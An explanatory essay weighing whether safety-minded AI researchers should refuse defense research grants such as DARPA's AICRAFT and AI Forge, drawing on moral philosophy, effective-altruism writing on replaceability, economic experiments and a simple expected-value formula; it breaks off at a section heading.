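# Does refused defense research money go to less careful teams? Counterfactual reasoning about declining defense grants for AI safety

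## What is the argument that refused defense money goes to someone else?

Defense agencies fund a lot of artificial intelligence research, and some of their money now goes to AI safety, the effort to make AI systems reliable and keep them under human control. Some safety-minded researchers refuse this money. Their critics argue that refusing achieves nothing, or does harm, because the agency will pay another team that cares less about safety. Both sides use "defense grants" loosely to include cooperative agreements and research contracts.

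The argument came up in early 2026 below an announcement for a project called AICRAFT. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was paying AE Studio, a software company, to lend its engineers to alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers or users intend. The project had room for six pilots of two weeks each. A researcher would bring an idea, spend about four hours discussing it, and receive a $1,000 stipend and a report on the results, while the engineers put in sixty hours or more. The most promising pilot might get another three months. AE Studio hypothesized that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, and it asked especially for risky ideas that no employer or funder was backing.

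The announcement appeared on a web forum where many alignment researchers post, and it met resistance. Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist, wrote that militaries are "effectively the worst possible actors" when it comes to misusing AI, and compared the call to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference. An AI system aligned to a military does what the military wants, and Rorvig thought this could not be the goal of people who care about safety. Rorvig wanted AI systems to have firm moral principles of their own.

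One commenter replied that this substituted moral purity for causal reasoning. If alignment researchers refused to work on anything the department funds, the commenter argued, the department would still build its AI systems, but the remaining talent would produce fewer and worse alignment properties. In the commenter's view, the refusal would therefore cause the outcome the researchers feared.

That reply is about alignment researchers refusing as a group. It has some force there, since few people with the right skills would be left, but the damage the commenter describes is large only when many refuse. If one researcher decides not to fill in the ten-minute application form, AE Studio can still fill six places, quite possibly with people who are just as careful. The thought that "my refusal changes nothing" is therefore most believable when few researchers refuse.

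### DARPA and its interest in safety

DARPA is the US military's agency for speculative research. The government created it after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. It has $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. Its program managers design the research programs, choose the projects and oversee them. They serve for limited terms and have wide freedom to take risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. AICRAFT was a "seedling", DARPA's word for a small early bet meant to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

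DARPA is part of the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. As of October 2026, the newer name rested on an executive order and Congress had not put it into law, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026). Both names therefore appear in current documents.

A defense department has practical reasons to pay for safety research, and *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's guide for university teams, states them openly. Military AI systems may operate where mistakes kill people, and may act faster than a human can supervise. Industry underfunds work on the resulting problems because solving them brings no quick commercial return. The AI Forge program, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of civilian basic science, covers three areas: interpretability (working out why a model behaves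 as it does), control (keeping it within limits that people set) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under deliberate attack). Several of its research challenges are ones a safety researcher might also choose, such as building secure enclosures for AI agents that may not be trustworthy, and training models to stop and ask for human guidance when the stakes are high. The sums are much larger than AICRAFT's. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Matthew Marge (2026), the program manager, offered universities projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year.

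AE Studio concluded from this that military demand should push alignment research forward, because no military can field a system that pursues hidden objectives. The argument has some merit, but AE Studio is not a neutral judge, since it advertises its alignment research to government and national security buyers. The department also has incentives that work against this. Its January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) is subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and in the AI memos it issued that month, it ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

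Even a department that wanted perfect reliability would not satisfy Rorvig, because a system that reliably does what its operators intend is only as good as their intentions. Anyone who expects the department to use such systems badly may think a more careful research team makes the problem worse, because it makes the weapons work. The commenter assumed instead that the systems will be built and that it is better if they behave well. Much of the disagreement over who else would take the money is about whether making these systems more reliable is a good thing.

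A different commenter defended AICRAFT by arguing that its money was in budget category 6.1, basic research, and so was the same kind of money that the NSF gives out. Categories 6.2 and 6.3, for applied research and advanced technology development, are closer to weapons. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), a paper that urges AI researchers to refuse military money, argues instead that the "basic" label gives scientists moral cover while still enlisting them in a military agenda. It draws on *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), which examined the department's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. It cites calls whose criteria included building long-term ties between university researchers and the department, or training students for the defense workforce. These calls are good evidence that the department wants more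 than papers from basic research, but they don't show that any particular 6.1 project ends in a weapon.

### Three terms

The argument rests on comparing what happens if a researcher accepts the money with what would happen if they declined it. The outcome of the choice not made is called the *counterfactual*. Suppose your friend would have taken a bus to work, but you drive them and they arrive ten minutes earlier. The counterfactual is the bus ride, so your lift saved them ten minutes, however long the drive was.

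*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do a person's work if that person did not. When a supermarket cashier calls in sick, a colleague covers the till, so the cashier is highly replaceable for the day. The replacement is not perfect, because customers wait a little longer.

*Fungibility* is the ease with which money meant for one purpose or recipient can move to another. For example, a grandmother gives a student $200 for textbooks the student was going to buy anyway. The student then has $200 to spare for concert tickets, so the gift in effect pays for the concert.

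Replaceability is how easily other people could do the work, and fungibility is how freely the money can be moved. A research program can have plenty of one and little of the other. An agency might be free to move its money but find nobody else able to do the work. Or it might have several able teams waiting for funding, but a budget that expires before it can sign a contract with any of them.

### The argument in four premises

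Written out in full, the case against refusing has four premises:

1. The agency will spend the money anyway.
2. It will spend it on the same kind of project.
3. The team that gets the money will be less careful.
4. Nothing else of importance follows from refusing.

If all four premises hold, refusing the money means the same project still gets done, but worse. Without the premise that the other team is less careful, the argument shows only that refusing changes nothing. That isn't a reason to *accept*, and a researcher who would rather spend the year on something else can agree with it and still refuse. People who make the argument often shift from this weaker version to the stronger one.

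The premises are also in tension. Other teams must be able to do the project for it to go ahead regardless, yet they must be noticeably worse at it for a refusal to do harm. Both can be true if competent teams are common and careful ones rare, but someone has to show that this is true of a given field. The commenter beneath the AICRAFT call took it for granted.

Mathematicians made a similar argument in the mid-1980s, when DARPA started a mathematics program with a budget of $10 million. Many said that taking military money was harmless because it merely drew funds "away from bombs". Bill Thurston turned such money down, and more than one person criticized his refusal on ethical grounds. Thurston (1987) replied in *Military Funding in Mathematics* that the whole federal budget for mathematics research was about 1/5000 of the military budget, roughly the price of one fighter plane. He argued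 that the military would not miss this money, and that in return it got access to researchers' minds, less opposition from scientists, and the prestige of universities, which helped it sell far bigger programs to Congress.

Thurston is disputing premise 4, that nothing else follows from refusing, and could have granted the other three. But an agency can replace a professor's prestige as well as their theorems. If one respected professor declines and another accepts, the agency still has a respected professor to show to Congress. Thurston's point is strongest when the person refusing is unusually eminent or refuses in public.

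The *signaling* reply is that a public refusal can change what other people do. When Microsoft was pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, some of its employees objected and met the familiar answer that another company would take it. In a letter quoted in Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, they replied that they would ask that company's workers to refuse too. If enough people refuse, there is no replacement, and premise 1 (the money will be spent anyway) fails along with premise 4. That is hard to achieve when there are many willing recipients. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 institutions taking part in the program's research forum. Joining a forum doesn't show that an institution can do good control research, so the number is better evidence about premise 1 than about how careful the replacement team would be.

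The reply about *opportunity cost* is also an objection to premise 4. A researcher who refuses may do something better with the time. This hardly matters for AICRAFT, where refusing saves only four hours, but it matters more for a year-long AI Forge project.

Two further replies dispute premise 2, that the money will go to the same kind of project, and both favor accepting the grant. The first is that funding for safety work is limited. Money that a safety-minded researcher turns down may leave safety research altogether, and then the whole project is lost, not just some of its quality. The second is that insiders can shape programs, so someone else would not have done the same project. For example, the political scientist Gene Sharp received a DARPA grant in 1968 and used it to study how nonviolent action brings about political change. Horgan, in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking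 Military Money?*, calls it a favorite example of well-spent Pentagon money. If Sharp had refused, DARPA is unlikely to have found a less careful team to write the same books, and would more likely have paid for something else.

A simpler way to challenge premise 3 is to ask who the other applicants are. A person could also accept all four premises and still refuse the money, on the ground that "someone else will do it" is no excuse for doing it oneself. Philosophers have long discussed this issue through the case of George, a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research.

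### Four ways to refuse

The strength of the argument also depends on when the researcher says no, because an agency has fewer options once a project is under way.

The earliest way to refuse defense money is not to apply for it. According to Trinity News, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers decided after finishing a PhD in the late 1970s never to take military funding. In the 1980s, more than 7,000 scientists signed a pledge to refuse work on President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defense plan, according to Responsible Statecraft. If there are more applicants than places, the agency doesn't have to do anything about a missing application and may never learn of it. Kuipers recognized this problem and called the refusal a "testimony", which has to be visible to be useful.

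*Declining an award* happens after the agency has made its choice, so the program manager knows about it and probably has a list of runners-up. In AICRAFT's case, AE Studio could have offered the place to the next applicant on its list. But that applicant would have brought a different idea, and AICRAFT was designed to find ideas that nobody else would test. For a scheme like that, the premise that the money goes to the same project is close to false.

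*Not renewing* means finishing the agreed work and then stopping. Google's employees pressed the company not to renew Project Maven, a contract to develop computer vision for military drones, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit the employees with slowing Google's move toward military work. The agency keeps what it has paid for and can look for a replacement before the contract ends.

*Leaving midway* is the most disruptive option. A replacement team has to take over unfinished experiments, and the researcher who leaves has already given the agency part of what it wanted. The amount of disruption depends on who does the work. AE Studio's engineers could probably have finished a two-week sprint without the researcher. If a university team left a $3 million AI Forge project after six months, the program manager would need people who could understand its code and data, and might well close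 the project instead.

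## Is it a good reason to accept that someone else would do the work anyway?

Suppose all four premises hold, and refusing would send the same project to a less careful team. Does that give a researcher a reason to accept? George the chemist faces this question in Bernard Williams's contribution to *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973).

George has just finished a PhD and can't find a job. His poor health rules out a lot of work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that the post would otherwise go to a young chemist with no such scruples, who would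 probably pursue the research with "greater zeal". The older man is helping George partly because this other chemist alarms him.

Utilitarians think the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being, so they seem bound to tell George to take the job. Williams looked for side effects that might change their answer and found none. George might feel terrible in the job, but if taking it is right, his guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards and can't count for much. He might set a bad example, but few people are watching him, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about weapons work. So premise 4, that refusing has no other important effects, is close to true in George's case.

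Williams still doubted the utilitarian answer, and he objected most to the reasoning behind it. Utilitarians hold George as responsible for what he lets the other man do as for what he does himself, an idea Williams called *negative responsibility*. This leaves out the ordinary thought that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons, but utilitarians count this conviction as just one source of satisfaction among many, and here the others outweigh it. He must then spend his working life on something he opposes because of what another man would otherwise do. Williams thought George would lose his *integrity*, the connection between his actions and his deepest commitments.

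Even Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor on a botanical expedition, will shoot one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, though he denied that this was obvious. If Jim accepts, nineteen people will live, and they are standing in front of him begging him to do it. George can expect only to slow weapons research, by an amount nobody can state. A defense research grant is usually more like George's case, since its benefits are also uncertain and distant.

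Williams admitted that examples like these exclude alternatives people might have, and that critics might raise this objection to George's case in particular. A real George might keep looking for work. A professor who turns down DARPA usually keeps a salary and can apply to another funder, so the professor is under much less pressure to accept than George is.

### Glover on making no difference

Two years later the philosopher Jonathan Glover defended the other side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover was a consequentialist, meaning he judged acts by their outcomes, but he didn't think this excused weapons scientists easily. He argued that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer, or as a torturer for the South African police, and that if "someone else will do it" were a sufficient defense by itself, it would excuse them too.

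People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover didn't think this helped, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be awful. But the scientist can describe the act more precisely, as taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone did that, things would turn out about as they would have anyway.

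Glover thought it more promising to look at the choice's other effects. A scientist who turns down the job can look for useful research instead. If the scientist takes it, the rival who misses out probably won't choose other work for its usefulness, so that work is less likely to help anyone. The choice also affects the moral climate of science. When an objector refuses on principle, colleagues may think a little less of weapons research, and the objector can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A rival who loses the job to the objector will complain about the job market, which does nothing to discredit such research.

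The job would also affect the scientist. Someone who accepts it intending to work as slowly as possible has to keep up a deception for years, and Glover doubted that people can confine dishonesty to one part of their lives. The scientist might also come to feel disgusted with themselves, however good their reasons were. This would matter beyond the discomfort, because Glover thought people generally need self-respect to act morally at all.

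These side effects don't always outweigh the reasons to take the job. Glover imagined a scientist with no influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, and conceded that taking the job might be better in that case. That scientist is much like George. An eminent AI researcher with several funders is in nearly the opposite position, so a consequentialist could tell George to accept and the researcher to refuse.

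Glover also dealt with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes just one bean from every bowl. No bandit noticeably harms any villager this time, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that where small harms add up, each person is responsible for a share of the total. By this principle, a researcher can't excuse a contribution to a bad weapons program by pointing out that it is tiny compared with the defense budget. But the principle doesn't show that refusing helps, because if another bandit would replace anyone who stayed home, the village would lose just as many beans.

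Glover's answer to Williams was about the harm that refusing can do to other people. He took a line from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which says in effect: let the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. Glover worried that people who live by this avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it. He compared them to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose guardian angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion. Other sinners grab hold of her to be pulled out too. She kicks them away because it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover thought we can admire the character of someone who refuses to take part and still judge the refusal to be a mistake.

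This reply works only if the refusal harms someone. If Jim refuses, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. If a lab declines an AI Forge project and an equally good lab takes it, the refusal may protect the first lab's conscience without harming anyone. The charge of self-indulgence therefore depends on premise 3, that the replacement team is less careful.

### MacAskill on careers

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill applied replaceability to career choice. He is one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money.

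His example is Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if she turns this one down, the charity will hire someone slightly worse at it. If Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, her taking the job saves one more life a week.

Sophie could instead take a job that pays $150,000 and give away $100,000 of it. Someone else would have filled that post too, but they would probably have given away very little, so nearly all of her donations are extra. MacAskill had other reasons for preferring the well-paid job, such as a donor's freedom to switch to a better charity at any time, but replaceability is the one that other people applied to harmful work.

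MacAskill made that move himself in the second half of the paper. He imagined that Sophie's well-paid job was with a petrochemical company. Her work there would add to carbon emissions, but so would the work of whoever took the job if she declined. Because she cares about the harm, unlike the typical petroleum engineer, she might even find ways to emit less. Nobody would be worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations would be better off. MacAskill argued that the world's poorest people would ask her to take it if they understood all this.

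A replacement would often harm different people. If Sophie speculates on wheat prices, she will make different trades from the person who would otherwise have taken the job, so some people will lose out who wouldn't have otherwise. MacAskill thought the job could still be justified, because Sophie foresees this harm but doesn't intend it. The job is easier to justify if she does less harm than her replacement would have. If she does as much or more, her donations have to do far more good than her trading does harm.

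MacAskill thought this argument might justify working for arms companies, which he called "morally controversial". He excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, which he thought there were overwhelming reasons to refuse.

MacAskill's real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill argued that anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an evil organization has to explain why people admire Schindler.

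MacAskill granted Williams's point about integrity in George's case but denied that most people are in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the work. Others have misunderstood their own commitment. For example, a campaigner who hates oil companies because of climate change might serve that cause best by working for one and donating the salary. Friedrich Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Marx's research, and MacAskill thought this showed more integrity than quitting would have.

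This means a researcher with no objection to military work can't cite integrity as a reason to decline a defense grant. One who objects because military AI might be unreliable may have a reason to take the money and help make the AI more reliable. But a researcher who thinks it wrong to help build weapons at all is in George's position, and MacAskill's paper gives that person no argument for accepting.

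Another problem with using these examples to defend defense grants is that George, Schindler and Sophie the engineer would all do less harm by doing less of what their employer wants. The only reason to want George in the job is that he would be a lukewarm weapons chemist. A safety-minded researcher who accepts a defense research grant, however, plans to do the job better than the replacement team. If the job is worth doing, that is good, and the researcher is like Sophie the doctor, who saves ten lives where her replacement would save nine. But to anyone who shares Rorvig's fear of reliable military AI, the careful researcher looks more like George's zealous rival, and it would be better for the less competent team to get the grant.

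### Why effective altruists gave the argument less weight

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd partly took this back in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015).

Todd still accepted that a person's true impact in a job is smaller than it looks, but he objected that people treated "smaller" as "close to zero". If half of the harm in a job would happen without you, you still cause the other half, which is a lot if the job does a lot of harm. The fraction is also hard to find out. An employer that loses its first choice may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, so the post stays empty and the first choice wasn't replaceable at all. Even if the employer finds someone, the top candidate is often much better than the next.

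Todd also thought that people had been too quick to ignore direct harm. Most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid harming someone even if that person would suffer the same harm anyway. It is wrong, for example, to shoot somebody just before a hitman would have. Consequentialists should also consider that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do it. Todd apologized for the group's early statements, which had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view and used it to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. He also worried that the argument had put people off good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

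In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn disputed the assumption that employers have a fixed number of places. Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who wanted to earn money to donate, hired everyone it could find who was good enough, which Kuhn called *threshold hiring*. If someone turns down a job at such a firm, no one replaces them, so the firm has one fewer employee and can do less harm if its work is harmful.

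Kuhn argued that people aren't fully replaceable at ordinary firms either. In the simplest economic model of a job market, an extra applicant pushes wages down slightly. Employers respond by hiring a few more people, while some workers decide that the job no longer pays enough and leave. On average, one extra applicant raises the number of people employed by

$$\frac{e_d}{e_s + e_d}$$

where $e_d$ (the elasticity of demand) is how strongly employers respond to a change in wages, and $e_s$ (the elasticity of supply) is how strongly workers respond. If the two are equal, each new applicant adds half a worker to the industry. With threshold hiring, $e_d$ is infinite and each new applicant adds a whole one.

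In the comments, Todd suggested that the usual figure is between 0.2 and 0.8. Paul Christiano, who had written his own analysis of replaceability, doubted that a firm's hiring threshold stays fixed. He argued that as more good people enter an industry, each one earns their firm less, so firms raise the threshold and a weaker candidate misses out after all. But he agreed that people who enter finance have some effect on its size, and that many uses of the replaceability argument make an analysis worse.

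It also matters what the replacement does instead. Suppose Ana takes a job that Ben would otherwise have had. Ben then takes a job that Carla would have had, and Carla looks for another. This *displacement chain* ends when somebody fills a post that would have stayed empty, or leaves the field. Ana's real impact is the sum of all the changes along the chain, and comparing her with Ben covers only the first.

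What Ben does next matters more to Ana if he cares about the same problems as she does, because he will probably do something she values, and her decision has made that possible. If he is a typical corporate applicant, she can more or less ignore what he does next. People further down the chain are less likely to share her priorities, so the later changes usually matter less to her.

Effective altruists came to call the older approach "single-player" thinking because it evaluates one person's choice while holding everyone else's fixed. In "multiplayer" thinking, the question is how a group can best divide the work. If the group has plenty of researchers but nobody to manage them, a good researcher might contribute more by running an organization. Single-player analysis can also lead several good candidates to turn down the same job, each expecting another to take it.

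### From jobs to grants

Some of these points change when the offer is a grant. In Kuhn's model, an extra applicant adds to the total because employers hire more people when wages fall. But if a grant program has a fixed budget and more good proposals than it can fund, an extra good proposal only displaces another. In Kuhn's terms, $e_d$ is close to zero, at least until the agency sets its next budget. Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8 is therefore a poor guide to a crowded grant competition, where a researcher may be *more* replaceable than a typical employee.

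Grant programs can also work like threshold hiring. A program manager might fund every proposal above a certain standard and leave the rest of the money for something else, so if a team turned down an award, the agency would fund one fewer project. A program on a narrow technical problem would work this way if it had money for four projects but received only three serious proposals. AICRAFT, which had six places, did not.

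Employers usually decide what a job involves before they meet the candidates, but researchers often propose their own projects. A replacement is therefore less likely to do the same work in research than in an ordinary job, unless the agency has set the problem. AI Forge falls in between, since DARPA chose the challenges and the universities choose how to tackle them.

Displacement chains also apply to defense grants, and they can change the verdict on a refusal. Suppose a safety-minded lab refuses an AI Forge project and the award goes to another university. If the second team would otherwise have done equally useful safety research with a charity's money, it now works in a defense program instead, and the charity's project may never happen. But if the team would otherwise have worked on targeting software, the refusal has led it to do safety research. The objection that the money will go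 to a less careful team covers only the start of the chain, and it might be good for such a team to spend a year on safety.

MacAskill's argument about donations doesn't apply to research grants, because Sophie can give her salary away but a research team has to spend its grant on the project. The project therefore has to be worth doing for its own sake or for what the team learns from it.

Integrity matters for grants as well as jobs, but grants are more complicated. George would have to work in the weapons laboratory himself, while a professor who accepts defense money can stay at a university, do research that might look much the same with a civilian funder, and stop when the project ends. But George would be deciding only for himself, whereas a large grant also pays for students and junior researchers. Some of them may have commitments that the professor doesn't share, so a professor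 with no qualms about the Pentagon could put a student in George's position.

### Replaceability as an excuse

People who invoke replaceability often stand to gain from it. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, who said in 2002 that if Britain closed down its defense industry, someone else would supply the arms. Boris Johnson made the stronger version of the argument in 2016, when he told members of parliament who wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia that other Western countries would fill the gap with "nothing like the same compunctions". Both claims could still be true, but when people stand to gain from the argument, there is reason to ask whether they use it because it is convenient.

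Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when their own choice may not matter. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, and offered each €10 to have mice killed. Participants read a description of how the mice would die and watched a video of it.

In one version, 124 people each chose whether to take €10 and have a mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. In the other, 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose to kill got €10, and if even one person did so, all eight mice died. A person's choice was therefore *pivotal*, meaning that it affected whether the mice died, only if the other seven all chose to save them.

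Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill a mouse. In the groups, 58.6% chose to kill, even though a pivotal choice there would kill eight mice instead of one. Every mouse in every group died.

Suppose a person thinks there is a probability $p$ that the other seven will all choose to save the mice. Giving up €10 saves the mice with probability $p$, so someone who cares only about outcomes should give up the money only if the mice's lives are worth more than €$10/p$ to them. For a person who decides alone, $p = 1$ and this threshold is €10. The median participant in the groups thought $p$ was about 10%, which raises the threshold to €100.

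Given how people chose, the true probability that one person's choice would be decisive was $0.414^7$, or about 0.2%. Most people had overestimated it, and with accurate beliefs the price would have been nearly €5,000. Falk and colleagues estimated that if people learned this from repeated play, almost everyone who reasoned from outcomes would eventually choose to kill. About 14% of the participants seemed to follow a rule against killing, regardless of what the others did.

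They found the same pattern when participants chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. In a version where participants decided one after another, hardly anyone donated after learning that an earlier participant had taken the money.

"Excuse" may not be the right word for all of this. The people who chose to kill were usually correct that the mice would die anyway, and a sincere consequentialist would have reasoned the same way. The participants also don't seem to have fooled themselves about the odds. They stated their beliefs after choosing and might have adjusted them to feel better, but when Falk and colleagues asked uninvolved people to predict the choices in the charity experiment, the predictions were very similar to the participants' beliefs. The mouse experiment does show that each person in a group can truthfully say that refusing alone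 would change nothing, while the group brings about something that many of them would have refused to do individually.

The experiment also differs from a grant competition because everyone who wanted the €10 got it, and nobody took anyone else's place. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied situations in which another person could step in and take the deal. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that people didn't use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway when a social norm condemned the selfish act. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do it in their place. In the published version (2023), they are more cautious and say only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

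If they are right, the excuse should tempt people most where a community hasn't agreed on what is acceptable. AI safety researchers haven't agreed about defense money, as the argument over AICRAFT showed. A researcher who finds "someone else will take it" persuasive could ask the program manager what would happen to the money if they declined it. Todd similarly advised job applicants to ask what the employer would do if it couldn't hire them.

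## How can the difference between accepting and refusing be estimated?

Suppose the program manager honestly says that the next team on the list would get the money. The researcher still has to estimate what that team would do with it and what else depends on the decision. To keep track of these effects, let $\Delta$ be the value of accepting the grant minus the value of refusing it. If $\Delta$ is above zero, accepting does more good.

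The units are arbitrary. "Value" means good or harm to the world as the researcher judges it, so two people who disagree about military AI will enter different numbers. The formula can help them see which parts of their disagreement matter, though it can't settle the disagreement.

### Building the formula

Let $A$ be the value of the project if the researcher does it. Someone who ignored the counterfactual would estimate only $A$. Even this takes some care, because $A$ is the value of adding one project to those that already exist. Benjamin Todd made this point about doctors in the podcast interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). A country's existing doctors treat the patients in most need, so he expected one more to do far less good than the average doctor. If an agency already pays ten teams to work on controlling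 AI agents, an eleventh will probably add less than the first ten did on average.

If the researcher refuses, the agency may pay a replacement team to do the same project. Let $p$ be the chance of this (the *replacement probability*) and $R$ the value of the project in that team's hands. The researcher should subtract the expected value of the replacement team's work, which leaves $A - pR$. With a grant, both $p$ and $R$ are usually uncertain. By contrast, MacAskill assumed that $p = 1$ when he compared Sophie's ten lives a week with her replacement's nine. In 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, Amy takes an opportunity that Bob might have taken and would have used equally well, so $R = A$ and only $p$ is uncertain.

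The researcher also gives up time. Let $T$ be the net value of what they would otherwise do with it. If the researcher would win a charity's grant and do work worth 8, but the charity would otherwise have funded someone else to do work worth 3, $T$ is 5. If a civilian funder would pay for the same project, $T$ is close to $A$ and taking the defense money gains little.

Let $T_R$ be the value of the other work the replacement team would do if the agency didn't need it. By accepting, the researcher frees that team with probability $p$, so the formula gains the term $pT_R$. 80,000 Hours calls this the impact of "freed up resources" and says people often leave it out.

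Leaving out freed time can do real damage. Suppose two equally good labs could each do a project worth 10, and each would otherwise do work worth 5. Each is certain that the other would take the award if it refused. If each ignores the time that accepting would free up for the other, it calculates $10 - 10 - 5 = -5$ and refuses, and the award goes to a third team that neither lab wanted to have it. If they count that time, each adds 5 and gets zero, which is correct because it makes no difference which of the two does the project. They still need to talk to each other to make sure that one of them accepts.

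With defense grants, $T_R$ can also be well below zero, for example if the other team would otherwise spend the year on targeting software.

With probability $1-p$, nobody does the project and the money buys something else, or nothing. Let $E$ be the value of that outcome. It is zero if the money lapses or pays for something the researcher considers neutral. The mathematicians of the 1980s who said they were drawing funds away from bombs implied that $E$ was very negative, which would be a reason to accept.

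The two remaining terms are $D$, the gain from shaping the program, which a researcher can get only by accepting, and $S$, the net effect of refusing on other people. $S$ includes reputation because, as 80,000 Hours points out, people's conduct affects how others see the communities they belong to. The sign of $S$ depends partly on what the researcher thinks of the work. If a refusal persuades other careful teams to stay away, the researcher would count that as a benefit if they think the project is harmful, or as a loss if they think it is useful.

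Put together, the formula is

$$\Delta = A + D + pT_R - pR - (1-p)E - T - S$$

If the researcher accepts, the world gets $A + D + T_R$. If the researcher refuses, the world gets $T + S$, plus either $R$ with probability $p$ or $E + T_R$ with probability $1-p$. Subtracting the expected value of refusing from the value of accepting gives the formula.

### A useful project

Both examples below are invented and use $D = 1$, $S = 1$, $T = 5$, $T_R = 2$ and $E = 0$.

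Suppose the project is a good one. The researcher would do work worth 10 and the replacement team, being less careful, would do work worth 6. Then

$$\Delta = 10 + 1 + 2p - 6p - 5 - 1 = 5 - 4p$$

Accepting is better by 5 if nobody would replace the researcher, but by only 1 if replacement is certain. A higher $p$ therefore weakens the case for accepting.

Critics of refusal who think the work is valuable weaken their own case when they say someone else is sure to take the money, because the best reason to accept money for good work is that nobody else would do it. They are right, though, that a less careful team would do it less well.

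### A harmful project

Now suppose the project does harm whoever does it, but a careless team would do much more. Set $A = -2$ and $R = -10$. Then

$$\Delta = -2 + 1 + 2p + 10p - 5 - 1 = 12p - 7$$

Accepting is better only if $p$ is above $7/12$, or about 0.58. If nobody would replace the researcher, accepting is worse by 7, because the researcher does harm that would not otherwise have happened and loses a year of better work. If replacement is certain, accepting is better by 5.

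At even odds, $\Delta$ is $-1$, so the researcher should refuse. Accepting prevents an expected 5 units of harm and causes only 2, but the researcher also gives up other work worth 5. The gains from shaping the program and freeing the other team are too small to make up the difference.

### Replaceability cuts both ways

Collecting the terms that contain $p$ shows why the two examples behave so differently:

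$$\Delta = (A + D - E - T - S) + p\,(E + T_R - R)$$

A higher $p$ favors accepting only if $R$ is less than $E + T_R$, meaning that the project in the replacement team's hands is worth less than what the money and that team would otherwise produce. The second bracket is $-4$ in the useful example and 12 in the harmful one.

$A$ doesn't appear in that bracket, so how much better the researcher is than the replacement team affects whether to accept, but not whether replaceability is a reason for or against accepting. Replaceability favors accepting only if the other team is so careless, or the work it would otherwise do so good, that one would rather it didn't do the project at all; being less careful than the researcher isn't enough. The commenter who defended AICRAFT feared "fewer and worse" alignment properties if researchers refused. Fewer and worse properties are still better than none,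 and someone who believes that should be reassured that another team is ready to take the project.

This also makes it hard to reduce replaceability to a single number. In the interview with Koehler, Todd defined a *replaceability factor* as a person's true impact divided by their apparent impact. A surgeon who seems to save 100 lives, but saves only 10 more than would have been saved without them, has a factor of 10%. Confusingly, a lower factor means that someone is more replaceable. Todd guessed that supply and demand alone would cut a typical person's impact by about half, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient".

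A factor like this is a convenient way to discount good work, but it doesn't work as a discount when the replacement would do serious harm. In the harmful example with $p = 1$, the researcher directly does 2 units of harm but prevents 10, so the project's net effect is $+8$ before counting anything else. The factor is then $-4$, which no general discount between zero and one could produce.

Todd advised spending less effort on replaceability, because it might change a person's impact by half while other uncertainties were much bigger. That is sensible for someone comparing charities that are all clearly doing good. But with a defense grant, people disagree about whether $A$ is positive, and the answer can reverse the effect of every other factor.

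### How much the answer depends on R and S

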